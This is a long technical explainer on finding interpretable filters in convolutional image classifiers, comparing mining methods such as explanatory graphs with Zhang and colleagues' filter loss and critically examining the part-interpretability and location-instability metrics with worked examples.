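# Finding interpretable features in the middle layers of convolutional networks, and how the methods compare with the filter loss

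## Filters, feature maps and the claim about the filter loss

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns from labelled examples to recognise what an image shows. Its first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the output of the previous one, and the last layer gives a score for each category, such as cat or horse. Training adjusts millions of weights until the scores fit the labels. Nobody decides in advance what the layers in between should respond to. A researcher who wants to know why a network classed a picture as a cat can search the trained network for features that a person would understand, or can change the training so that such features form.

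### From pixels to feature maps

These networks consist mainly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights, often three positions wide and three high. The filter slides over the layer's input. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the input numbers underneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Suppose the weights are −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The products cancel out over a patch of even grey but add up to a large number where a dark area on the left meets a bright one on the right, so this filter detects one kind of vertical edge. Filters in higher layers work the same way, but their input is the output of other filters.

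A filter's results for one image, arranged by position, form an n × n grid of numbers called the filter's feature map. A layer with 512 filters produces 512 of these grids. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses the term for the whole stack of grids that a layer produces, while *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) also uses it for the grid of a single filter. The narrower sense is more useful for studying what a single filter responds to.

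Each number in a feature map depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a formula for the width of that region in a network without branches:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. The receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1, and 5 after two. It grows much faster in VGG-16, a widely used network with thirteen convolutional layers, because pooling layers between some of them halve the width of the maps. By the thirteenth convolutional layer, the formula gives 196 pixels, in an image 224 pixels wide. This is an upper limit, and the survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018)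 notes that the region actually driving an activation is smaller than the filter sizes imply.

A filter with a receptive field of 5 pixels cannot respond to a whole head, only to an edge, a colour or a small patch of texture. Filters in later layers cover more of the image and can combine what earlier ones have detected. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 unit by unit and found edge and curve detectors in the early layers and detectors for floppy ears or wheels in later ones. It also traced how the network assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The paper reports that many researchers doubt such interpretations, some because they think these networks respond mostly to texture. It is hard to tell a detector for an object from a detector for a texture that nearly always comes with the object. Later layers therefore tend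 to detect parts of objects, but a filter that fires on cats' heads might be responding to a pattern of fur.

### Filters with more than one meaning

Suppose that a filter in an upper layer gives this 6 × 6 feature map for a photograph of a cat (the numbers are invented):

```
0  1  0  0  0  0
1  8  1  0  0  0
0  1  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  1  0
0  0  0  1  6  1
0  0  0  0  1  0
```

The peak of 8 lies on the cat's head and the peak of 6 on one of its legs. If a researcher labels this a head filter, the label doesn't account for 10 of the 22 units of activation. The filter still responds if the next photograph shows only the cat's legs, so a strong response alone doesn't show which part was in the photograph. This is a mixed filter, which much of the literature calls "polysemantic".

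*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017), which introduced the filter loss, gives the example of a filter that responds to both the head and the leg of a cat. The explanatory-graph paper by Zhang and colleagues mentions a filter that responds to the head and the neck of a horse. That example is less convincing, since the neck joins the head and a single detector for the whole region would behave in much the same way. Better evidence comes from outside this group. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They generated images that excite the unit strongly and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies in them, with no subtle property common to all three. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists two further groups of researchers who noticed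 units in vision models firing on unrelated concepts.

Mixed filters cause problems beyond labelling. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately. Pictures of what activates a filter can also mislead. According to Zhang and colleagues, the usual visualisation methods either show only one of a mixed filter's patterns or produce a confused image. For the invented map, the picture might well show only a clear cat's head.

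### Mining a finished network, or training a cleaner one

Olah and colleagues name two possible remedies, which are to "unfold" a network so that its mixed units become pure features, or to train networks that do not mix features in the first place. In their survey, Zhang and Zhu likewise distinguish methods that disentangle a trained CNN from methods that learn interpretable layers. In 2018 they knew of only a few attempts at the second approach, which they thought was harder.

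Mining is the search for interpretable features in a trained network, without changing its weights. It produces a description of the network, such as a list of recurring activation peaks and the object part each one seems to mark.

The filter loss belongs to the other strategy. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training objective for each filter in the top convolutional layers, without needing labels for object parts. For an n × n feature map, the penalty favours maps that match exactly one of n² + 1 ideal patterns: a single peak at one of the n² positions, or no activation at all when the filter's part is missing from the image. A 6 × 6 map therefore has 37 ideal patterns. A map with one peak on the head and another on the leg fits none of them well, so training pushes the filter to stop responding to one of the two. Zhang and colleagues said they expected this to reduce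 accuracy slightly.

### A decision tree that needs one part per filter

The claim about the filter loss comes from *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019). The paper's main aim is to break down each prediction of a CNN into contributions from object parts, so that a user can see, for example, that a head filter contributed 2.32% and a feet filter 0.72%.

Their derivation starts at the top convolutional layer. The layers above it turn the feature maps into a score, and for any single image those layers amount to a linear function. The score $y$ is therefore a weighted sum of all the activations plus a constant:

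$$y = \sum_{h,w,d} g^{(h,w,d)}\, x^{(h,w,d)} + b$$

where $x^{(h,w,d)}$ is the activation at row $h$ and column $w$ of filter $d$'s feature map, and $g^{(h,w,d)}$ is its weight for that image. With 512 feature maps of 14 × 14, as in VGG-16, the sum has 100,352 terms, and no one can read an explanation of that length. Zhang and colleagues shorten it by adding up each feature map into one number, scaled by the filter's usual level of activation, and by averaging the weights over the map. This leaves

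$$y \approx \mathbf{g}^{T}\mathbf{x} + b$$

with one term per filter. They justify the step by the single peak that the filter loss produces. When a filter responds in only one place, one number can stand for the signal from one part.

Then they assign each filter the name of one part and add up the terms of all the filters with the same name. A mixed filter would make these sums misleading. The invented cat map, for example, sums to 22. If its filter were labeled "head", all 22 units would count as evidence from the head, although 10 of them came from the leg, and no later step separates the two.

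The tree groups images by the network's reasons for classifying them. It starts with a separate linear rule for each image of the target category and merges similar rules pair by pair, as long as the gain in simplicity outweighs the loss in discrimination. Nodes near the root represent reasons shared by many images, such as those of standing birds of various species, while nodes near the leaves cover only a few images.

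None of this checks whether the part names are right. For the bird networks, Zhang and colleagues named each filter after the nearest of four landmarks (breast, forehead, nape and tail), so every filter received a name whether or not it responded to that part. They concede in their conclusion that the filter loss "can only roughly" tie a filter to a part without part labels to train on, and that a filter may respond to unrelated things in a few difficult images.

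### The claim and its two points of comparison

The tree might also be built on features mined from an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues address this in two sentences. They write that in theory their method also works with other techniques for mining interpretable features in middle layers, and they cite two. They say they did not use these because "the filter loss usually ensures more meaningful features than the other approaches".

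The paper gives no figures or reference to support this judgement, and it builds every tree on networks with the filter loss. Its experiments measure how closely the tree follows the network. For VGG-16 networks on thirty animal categories, for example, the networks classified 96.7% of images correctly on average, and the second layer of the trees classified 94.4% correctly. A tree could score as well on filters that mean nothing to a person. The claim is also loosely worded. The paper doesn't identify the exceptions that "usually" allows, or define "meaningful". "The other approaches" most naturally refers to the two cited works, but a reader could easily take the claim as a judgement on mining in general.

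The first cited work is the explanatory graph, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2018. This method separates the part patterns that are mixed together in the filters of a trained network. Each recurring part pattern in a filter's feature maps becomes a node of a graph, and edges connect patterns that appear together in a stable spatial arrangement. A longer version, *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018), also represents different part patterns from one filter as different nodes.

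In the other cited work, *Neural Activation Constellations*, Simon and Rodner (2015) have a different purpose. They want to distinguish categories that look very similar, such as bird species, and so need to locate parts without anyone marking them by hand. They treat each channel of a trained network as a detector for one part, with one location per image, and keep the channels whose locations form a consistent arrangement across images. They do not try to separate the meanings of a mixed filter or to explain the network.

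The three methods would treat the invented cat map differently. The explanatory graph could turn it into two nodes, one for the head and one for the leg. Simon and Rodner's method would reduce it to a single point, probably on the head, then keep or reject the whole channel according to how steady that point is across images. A filter trained with the filter loss would ideally not produce the second peak at all.

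Quanshi Zhang and Ying Nian Wu, two of the people who made the claim, also co-authored the papers on the filter loss and the explanatory graph. They knew both methods unusually well, which gives their opinion some weight, but they were also comparing their own newer method with their older one.

Whether they were right depends first on what "meaningful" means. If a meaningful feature is one that matches a named part, researchers can measure how much its active region overlaps with hand-drawn outlines of heads and torsos. But a filter may respond reliably to the patch between a cat's ear and its eye, which has no name, and Zhang and colleagues state that a filter's part need not have an explicit name. For such a filter, it makes more sense to measure whether its peak stays at a steady distance from known landmarks as the animal and the pose change. The two standards can give different results,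 because a filter whose peak moves around the torso may overlap with "torso" in every image but still be unstable relative to the landmarks.

The comparison also depends on which features are included. An average over all the filters in a layer includes the bad ones, while mining methods discard what does not fit. The explanatory graph treats some peaks as noise, and Simon and Rodner keep only a small selection of channels. A fair test would have to account for the advantage this selection gives mining methods.

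Mining leaves the network's predictions unchanged, whereas the filter loss produces a different network, whose accuracy may differ and whose explanations do not apply to the original. The filter loss is therefore little help to someone who has to explain the decisions of a system already in use. Zhang and colleagues also call it incompatible with the skip connections of residual networks, which carry a layer's output past the layers directly above it. They had already built explanatory graphs for both residual networks and VGG-16.

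## How the meaning and stability of a filter are measured

Zhang and colleagues support the filter loss with two metrics. Part interpretability is the share of images in which a filter's active region overlaps the named part it matches best. Location instability is how much the distance between a filter's peak activation and a landmark, such as the centre of the head, varies across images.

### Overlap with a named part

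The first step is to decide where a filter counts as active. Zhang and colleagues collect the activations at every position of filter $f$'s feature maps, over many images, and choose a threshold $T_f$ that only the top 0.5% exceed:

$$p(x_{ij} > T_f) = 0.005$$

A 14 × 14 map has 196 positions, so on average about one position per image passes the threshold. Some images contain several active positions and others none. Because each filter has its own threshold, a filter with weak responses has as many active positions as one with strong responses.

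The active positions then have to be scaled up to the size of the photograph. Each becomes a disc around the centre of its receptive field, and the discs together form the filter's region $R_f(I)$ on image $I$. Zhang and colleagues compare this region with a hand-drawn outline of part $k$, written $Q_k(I)$, by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two share divided by the area that they cover together:

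$$\mathrm{IoU}_{f,k}(I) = \frac{\operatorname{area}\left(R_f(I) \cap Q_k(I)\right)}{\operatorname{area}\left(R_f(I) \cup Q_k(I)\right)}$$

Suppose the region covers 3,000 pixels, a cat's head covers 4,000, and they share 1,500. Together they cover 5,500 pixels, so the IoU is 1,500/5,500, or about 0.27. This is above the cut-off of 0.2, so the filter counts as matching the head in this image.

For each part, Zhang and colleagues take the images that contain it and work out the share in which the filter passes the cut-off. The filter's score is its share for the best part:

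$$P_{f,k} = \operatorname*{mean}_{I \text{ with part } k} \mathbf{1}\left(\mathrm{IoU}_{f,k}(I) > 0.2\right), \qquad P_f = \max_k P_{f,k}$$

A filter that matches the head in 80% of images and the tail in 10% scores 0.8. A layer's score is the average over all its filters.

The 0.5% threshold and the use of IoU come from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method for labelling filters and accepts a label at an IoU of 0.04. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.2 because they think object parts need a stricter criterion than colours and textures. The two cut-offs can't be compared directly, because they apply to different quantities. *Network Dissection* computes one IoU over the whole dataset by dividing the total intersection by the total union, so every image in which the filter misses the concept lowers the IoU. The version for parts computes a separate IoU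 for each image, so a miss only lowers the share of images that pass the cut-off.

The two groups also summarise a layer differently. Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts that its filters detect, so a hundred head detectors add one to the total. Zhang and colleagues average the filters' part interpretability, which would be high even for a layer of only head detectors. This difference matters for the filter loss because Zhang and colleagues found that their networks usually encoded heads in the top layer.

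### Steadiness of the peak

Location instability needs no outlines. Zhang and colleagues introduced it with the explanatory graph, on the reasoning that a detector for the shoulder should stay at roughly the same distance from the head in every image. They take the position $\hat\mu$ with the highest activation in the feature map, project it onto the photograph, and measure its distance to landmark $k$ as a fraction of the image's diagonal:

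$$d_I(p_k, \hat\mu) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{p}_k - \mathbf{p}(\hat\mu) \rVert}{\sqrt{w^2 + h^2}}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_k$ is the position of the landmark, $\mathbf{p}(\hat\mu)$ is the centre of the peak's receptive field, and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the image. The deviation for one filter and one landmark is the standard deviation of this distance across images:

$$D_{f,k} = \sqrt{\operatorname{var}_I\left[d_I(p_k, \hat\mu)\right]}$$

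Averaging $D_{f,k}$ over the landmarks and then over the filters gives the location instability of the layer. A lower value is better.

In an invented example with four photographs, one filter's peak lies at distances of 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20 from the centre of the head, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. A second filter's distances are 0.05, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.30, which have the same mean of 0.20 but a standard deviation of about 0.127. In an image 224 pixels square, the peak typically varies by 4 or 5 pixels for the first filter and 40 for the second. A filter in the top layer of VGG-16 could hardly be more stable than the first, because neighbouring positions in a 14 × 14 map lie 16 pixels apart on the photograph, and rounding the peak to the nearest position produces a deviation of about 0.015 by itself.

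In the filter-loss papers, the deviation is computed for each filter on the 100 images that activate it most strongly among those containing the landmark, then averaged over every filter in the layer. In the explanatory-graph paper, Zhang and colleagues used the top 20 images and the 500 strongest patterns or filters. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable, even where the dataset and landmarks are the same.

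When a network distinguishes several categories, evaluators must also choose which animal's landmarks to use for each filter. Zhang and colleagues assign each filter in their own networks to the category that activates it most. For each filter in ordinary networks, they choose the category that gives the lowest deviation. That choice favours the ordinary networks, so it cannot explain an advantage for the filter loss.

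### Three datasets of annotated animals

Both metrics depend on images in which people have marked the parts. Zhang and colleagues use three datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Part annotations | Landmarks for location instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC Part | six animal categories: bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep | outlines of 107 parts in total | head, neck, torso |
| CUB200-2011 | about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species | centre points of 15 landmarks | head, back, tail |
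| ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part | 30 animal categories | boxes around heads and legs | head, front legs |

These landmarks were chosen because they appear most often in the test images. The tests used only animals because they bend and change shape, which makes their parts hard to locate. The results therefore don't show how the metrics behave on rigid objects such as cars or chairs.

Computing IoU with a part requires an outline of that part, and only Pascal VOC Part has outlines, so all the part-interpretability figures come from its six categories. Zhang and colleagues merge the dataset's many small segments into four or five large parts for each animal. For a bird, the "torso" includes the neck and wings, and the "head" includes the beak and eyes. For a cat, the head, eyes, ears and nose form one part, the torso and neck form another, and the front legs, the back legs and the tail are each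 one part.

This merging hides some detail. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), an extended version of the filter-loss paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also named the filters by hand. In the network for cats, they assigned 55.8% of the filters to the eye and 32.7% to the nose and mouth. The metric compares all these filters with the whole head. A filter that switches between the eye and the nose could therefore score as well as one that always responds to the eye. A very precise eye detector could fail because its region covers too little of the head.

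### How a filter can score well without a clear meaning

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge some of these weaknesses. Part interpretability assumes that the part a filter detects has a name, which training does not guarantee. They say this is why their cut-offs, and those of Bau and colleagues, are so loose.

They also concede that existing methods estimate the size of a receptive field only approximately, which can greatly affect the IoU. If an active position lies inside a head of 4,000 pixels, a disc with a radius of 15 pixels gives the filter an IoU of 0.18, which fails, while a radius of 20 pixels gives the same filter 0.31, which passes. Location instability avoids this problem because it uses only the centre of the receptive field, and it can also give a good score to a filter for half a head. Zhang and colleagues prefer it for these reasons, but they describe the choice of metric as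 "still an open problem".

IoU is a sensible choice because it penalizes concepts that are too general. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares it with recall, here the share of a neuron's active images that show the proposed concept. If a neuron fires only on cats and dogs, recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", while IoU is perfect only for "pet". The cut-off of 0.2 loses part of this advantage, since an IoU of 0.21 then counts as much as a perfect match.

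A more serious weakness is that taking the maximum over parts hides whether a filter also matches other parts. Zhang and colleagues note that one filter may match several parts in an image, but they do not discuss what is lost by keeping only the best. In the invented feature map with a peak of 8 on a cat's head and a peak of 6 on its leg, assume that both peaks pass the threshold and that the filter's region covers 4,000 pixels. Of these, 2,000 lie on a head of 3,000 pixels and 1,500 on a leg of 2,500. The IoU is 0.4 for the head and 0.3 for the leg, so the filter matches both. If it matches heads in 80% of images and legs in 60%, its part interpretability is 0.8, the same as for a filter that matches heads in 80% of images and nothing else.

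Location instability doesn't reveal the second meaning either, because it uses only the highest peak. As long as the head produces the stronger response, the mixed filter looks like a stable head detector. Using only the 100 highest-scoring images makes this more likely, since the filter may respond to legs mainly in images that activate it less. Activation purity, a separate measure, is how much of a filter's activation lies near its peak.

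The networks with the filter loss also contain a mask layer, which removes activations far from the highest peak, and Zhang and colleagues compute part interpretability after the mask. It has therefore already removed any response to a leg far from that peak when they measure the overlap, whereas an ordinary network's maps still contain such responses. Measuring after the mask reasonably describes what the next layer receives, but the mask alone could raise the score, even if the filter loss had not changed what the filter responds to.

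### How a peak can look steady without following a part

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a snake. The distance between its head and its tail changes as it moves, so a perfect tail detector would have a high instability relative to the head. The same must be true to a lesser degree of a cat that curls up or a bird that turns towards the camera, so even a perfect head filter will have some deviation relative to the tail. A moderately high value can therefore reflect the animal's pose rather than a fault in the filter, and the value can also be misleadingly low.

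Distance does not capture direction, a limitation that the papers do not discuss. If a peak lies above the head in one image and equally far below it in the next, the deviation is zero. Using several landmarks helps, because few points share the same set of distances to all of them. With two landmarks, as in the ILSVRC dataset, there are generally two such points, one on each side of the line through the landmarks. With three landmarks there is only one, unless the landmarks lie in a straight line, but the head, back and tail of a bird often nearly do. Ignoring direction also helps when a photograph is flipped so that a bird faces left instead of right, because a good detector's peak stays the same distance from the head although the direction reverses.

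The crops create a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues cropped each image to the animal's bounding box, so the body fills the image. If a filter's peak always fell at the centre, whatever the image showed, its location instability would depend only on how much the landmarks move around. For a landmark equally likely to be anywhere in a square image, the standard deviation of its distance from the centre would be about 0.10, compared with about 0.175 for the distance between a peak and a landmark that both fell at random.

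In the single-category tests, location instability averaged between 0.137 and 0.150 on the three datasets for ordinary networks, and between 0.065 and 0.096 for networks with the filter loss. The imaginary filter, which detects nothing, would score lower than the average filter in every ordinary network. Its score would probably be below 0.10, since heads and backs are not scattered evenly over a cropped photograph. Measuring part interpretability would not reliably rule out such a filter, because the centre of a cropped animal is usually its torso. Zhang and colleagues labelled 75% of the filters in the horse network "torso".

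The filter loss does not necessarily produce such filters. In the sample images in both papers, the active regions follow heads to different places. But Zhang and colleagues compared their filters only with other networks' filters, not with a fixed point, so the reported averages do not show how much of the improvement comes from following a part.

Neither metric works for textures. A filter that reliably detects fur has a clear meaning, but its peak may fall on the flank in one image and on the neck in the next, so its location instability is high. It also has no single part to overlap with. Zhang and colleagues evaluate only parts and say that their networks are unsuited to textures, so this limitation matters little when they assess how well the filter loss produces part detectors. It would matter in a comparison with mining methods that can also find textures.

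Adding texture labels doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, asked people to judge labels for the top convolutional layer of a network that recognises places. The raters approved of the automatic labels for 75% of the part detectors but only 39% of the texture detectors. They approved of descriptions written by other people for 96% of the same texture detectors. There were only 16 part detectors and 23 texture detectors, but the gap suggests that people can make sense of many texture filters that an overlap score labels poorly.

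### Whether the metrics agree

Zhang and colleagues report both metrics for the same networks on Pascal VOC Part, so the two can be roughly compared. On average, filters trained with the filter loss both overlap better with parts and have steadier peaks than ordinary filters in all four network designs.

The two metrics rank the networks with the filter loss differently. VGG-16 has the highest part interpretability, 0.770, but also the worst location instability, 0.096. VGG-S, an older and shallower design, has a part interpretability of only 0.390, but its location instability is 0.089, close to the best value of 0.088. For sheep, adding the filter loss to VGG-S worsened part interpretability from 0.287 to 0.251 but improved location instability from 0.141 to 0.088. The metrics may differ partly because overlap depends on the estimated size of a receptive field, which varies between designs.

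Recent work on other kinds of vision features gives mixed results. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) studies features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large set of features from another network's activations. It compares the usual metrics, such as how accurately the features reconstruct the original activations and how few are active at once, with an automated test of meaning. In that test, a language model reads captions for patches of five images, along with the feature's activation on each patch, and proposes an explanation of the feature. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on ten other images, half of which activate it strongly. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

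The usual metrics did not correlate with one another or with this test, which Chiaburu and colleagues had checked in a user study. They conclude that no single metric of this kind is enough to establish that a feature is interpretable. But most of the metrics they tested describe the features' mathematical structure, and none compares a feature with annotated parts. Their result is a reason not to treat a metric as a measure of meaning just because it is convenient, but it isn't direct evidence against part interpretability or location instability.

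Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found better agreement between two measures based on human judgement. Some participants clicked where in a new image they expected a feature to respond, while others described in words what the feature represented. Across six vision models, the clicking scores correlated at 0.84 with how well the descriptions fitted the images and at 0.82 with how far different people's descriptions agreed. The two tasks roughly correspond to asking where a filter responds and what it should be called. The correlations are uncertain because they come from only six models. They also concern averages for whole models, so a particular feature could still be easy to locate and hard to name.

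Colin and colleagues also corrected the clicking scores for chance, so that a click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5 for every feature, whether its response is concentrated or spread out. They had found that participants in an older kind of test did better than chance even with almost no information about the feature, and by different amounts for different networks. Correcting for this reversed the order of the two networks they checked. A fixed central point could provide a similar baseline for location instability, and every filter would have to score better than it.

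## How the filter loss works

The filter loss compares each feature map with the n² + 1 ideal patterns, which Zhang and colleagues call templates. Training adjusts the filter until each of its maps resembles one of the templates.

### Templates for one peak or none

Each of the n² positive templates stands for one possible position of the part. The template for position $\mu$ is itself an n × n grid, with this value at row $i$ and column $j$:

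$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert [i,j]-\mu \rVert_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

The distance $\lVert [i,j]-\mu \rVert_1$ is the number of steps from $\mu$ to $[i,j]$ along rows and columns. The template's value is highest at $\mu$, where it equals $\tau$, and falls with distance until it reaches $-\tau$. A single negative template, $T^-$, is $-\tau$ everywhere and represents images without the part. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau = 0.5/n^2$ and $\beta = 4$. In the journal paper, they start from about the same $\beta$ but update it during training.

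To score a map $x$ against a template $T$, one multiplies the two grids entry by entry and adds up the products:

$$s(x,T) = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\, t_{ij}$$

Both papers write this as the trace of a matrix product. The journal paper expands the trace with $t_{ji}$, which would compare the map with a template flipped across its diagonal. But its gradient formula uses $t_{ij}$, so the sum above must be the intended one.

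For n = 3, $\tau$ is about 0.056. Divided by $\tau$, the template for the top left corner is:

```
  1    -1/3   -1
-1/3    -1    -1
 -1     -1    -1
```

A map with a single activation of 9 in that corner scores 9$\tau$, or 0.5. If the opposite corner also has an activation of 9, the score drops to 0, because the second activation subtracts 0.5. The template for the opposite corner also gives 0, and every other template gives −0.67 or −1. The activations nearly cancel in the invented cat map from the first section too, where n = 6. Against the template centred on the head, the head's activations add 9.3$\tau$ and the leg's subtract 10$\tau$.

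On the 14 × 14 maps of VGG-16, the templates allow activation to be more spread out. An interior template is positive up to three steps from its centre, an area of 25 of the 196 units, while a template centred on a corner is positive on only 10. At its widest, the positive area is seven units across, which corresponds to 112 pixels, or half the width of the input image. Two equal peaks three steps apart score 1.14 times as much as one alone, so a filter that responds to both a cat's eye and its nose may match a template very well. For a given peak height, the best match is a patch of activation that fills the whole positive area, so the loss does not favour sharp spikes.

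### From scores to mutual information

The next step turns the scores into probabilities. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be the set of maps that the filter produces for the training images. Then

$$p(x\mid T) = \frac{e^{s(x,T)}}{Z_T}, \qquad Z_T = \sum_{x' \in \mathbf{X}} e^{s(x',T)}$$

This is the probability of drawing map $x$ from the set when the part is at the location $T$ represents. It depends on how well $x$ fits the template compared with the filter's other maps.

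A map of zeros scores 0 against every template, so only the comparison with other maps can connect it with the negative template. Activations are never below zero, so 0 is the highest score any map can have against the negative template, while many maps score higher than 0 against a positive template. Suppose a filter has ten 3 × 3 maps, one empty and nine with a single peak of 90, each at a different position. The empty map has a probability of 0.94 under the negative template and only 0.007 under a corner template.

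Zhang and colleagues also assign each template a prior probability, which is $\alpha/n^2$ for each positive template and $1-\alpha$ for the negative one, with $\alpha = n^2/(1+n^2)$. This makes all the templates equally probable, at 1/10 each for n = 3 and 1/197 for n = 14. On a 14 × 14 map, the assumed probability that the part is present is therefore 99.5%. This figure is a convention rather than an estimate, since most images given to a network that distinguishes six animals lack any given cat part.

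The filter loss is the negative mutual information between the maps and the templates:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -\sum_{T} p(T) \sum_{x \in \mathbf{X}} p(x\mid T)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_T p(T)\,p(x\mid T)$$

Mutual information measures how much one learns about the part's location from the map. It is zero if one learns nothing, and it can't exceed $\log_2(n^2+1)$ bits, which is 3.32 for n = 3 and 7.62 for n = 14. The ten maps in the example reach about 3.2 bits.

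Unlike location instability, this measure rates a filter poorly if its peak always falls at the centre of the image. The filter's mutual information is zero if its map is the same for every image. On a 3 × 3 map, it is only about 0.47 bits even if the filter fires strongly at the centre for every cat and not at all for other images.

But the formula does not take into account what the image shows at the peak. A filter that fired at one random position in each image could have as much mutual information as one that followed a cat's head. The rest of the network links filters to parts. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so where it fires depends only on what the layer below detects, and the classification loss favours patterns that help to recognise the animal.

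Zhang and colleagues also relate their method to the information bottleneck, the idea that a network should discard whatever its task does not require. The conference paper describes the filters as maximising the mutual information between the input image and the feature maps, whereas the journal paper describes them as minimising it. Only minimising it fits the bottleneck idea. The filter loss uses a different quantity, the mutual information between feature maps and part locations.

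### Whether the part is present, and where

Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the template before one sees the map, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With $\mathbf{T}$ for the set of all templates and $H$ for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, the loss becomes

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\mathbf{T}\mid \mathbf{X})$$

The first term depends only on the prior, so training can't change it. Zhang and colleagues split the second into uncertainty about whether the part is present and uncertainty about where it is:

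$$H(\mathbf{T}\mid \mathbf{X}) = H(\mathbf{T}'\mid \mathbf{X}) + \sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+,x)\,H(\mathbf{T}^+\mid X=x)$$

Here $\mathbf{T}^+$ is the set of positive templates, and $\mathbf{T}' = \{T^-,\mathbf{T}^+\}$ treats that whole set as a single option.

To derive the split, let $\tilde p_\mu = p(T_\mu\mid x)/p(\mathbf{T}^+\mid x)$ be the probability of location $\mu$ when the part is present. Replacing $p(T_\mu\mid x)$ by $\tilde p_\mu\, p(\mathbf{T}^+\mid x)$ inside the logarithm gives, for one map,

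$$-\sum_\mu p(T_\mu\mid x)\log p(T_\mu\mid x) = -p(\mathbf{T}^+\mid x)\log p(\mathbf{T}^+\mid x) \;-\; p(\mathbf{T}^+\mid x)\sum_\mu \tilde p_\mu \log \tilde p_\mu$$

The first term on the right belongs to the entropy of presence or absence. The second is $p(\mathbf{T}^+\mid x)$ times the spatial entropy, which must therefore be

$$H(\mathbf{T}^+\mid X=x) = -\sum_\mu \tilde p_\mu \log \tilde p_\mu$$

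The conference and journal papers both omit the minus sign from this formula. That can't be right, because the result would never be positive, and minimising it would spread the activation over as many locations as possible. The text around the formula correctly describes the aim as low spatial entropy.

In the 3 × 3 example, a map with one peak of 90 in a corner has a spatial entropy of about 0.03 bits. Adding a second peak of 90 in the opposite corner makes the two corner templates fit equally well, which raises the entropy to about 1.03 bits. The entropy separates these two cases only if the peaks are strong. With a single peak of 9, the correct template would have a probability of only about 0.2 if the normalisers $Z_T$ were equal.

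Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss makes a filter respond to a single specific part across many images, but the spatial term supports a weaker conclusion. It is computed on each map separately and requires only one active region in each. A filter may respond to a cat's face in photographs from the front and to its tail in those from behind. If the two never appear together, every map has one peak, and the spatial entropy stays low. If both are visible in the same photograph and far enough apart, the filter produces two peaks, and the loss penalises it. The method can therefore separate a head from a leg in pictures of whole animals, but it is less able to separate patterns that replace each other as the viewpoint changes.

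The other term, $H(\mathbf{T}'\mid \mathbf{X})$, is supposed to tie each filter to one category, because positive templates are meant to represent the filter's own category and the negative template the rest. But the formula contains no category labels, so its value is low whenever the maps show clearly whether the filter is active, even if the filter fires for half the cats and half the dogs. The labels enter only when the training procedure computes the gradient.

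### The gradient and its sign

Training needs to know how a small change in each activation would affect the loss. Zhang and colleagues add the gradient of the filter loss to that of the classification loss:

$$\frac{\partial \mathrm{Loss}}{\partial x_{ij}} = \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathrm{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial L(\hat y_k, y_k^*)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

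Here $L$ compares the network's prediction $\hat y_k$ for image $k$ with the true label $y_k^*$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the filter loss. The combined gradient passes down to the lower layers, so training for single peaks changes those layers too. In both published papers, $\lambda$ is proportional to the filter's average peak activation divided by the epoch number. If the activations stayed the same, the filter loss would have a tenth of its initial weight in the tenth epoch. In an online version of the conference paper, Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ times the average peak activation and do not divide by the epoch number.

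Before computing the gradient, they assign each filter to the category whose images activate it most:

$$\hat c = \operatorname*{argmax}_c\; \operatorname*{mean}_{I \in \mathbf{I}_c} \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}$$

where $\mathbf{I}_c$ is the set of training images from category $c$, and $x$ is the filter's map for image $I$. If the total activation averages 40 on cats and 25 on dogs, it becomes a cat filter. For an image of a cat, its target template $\hat T$ is then the positive template at the map's highest peak. For any other animal, $\hat T$ is the negative template.

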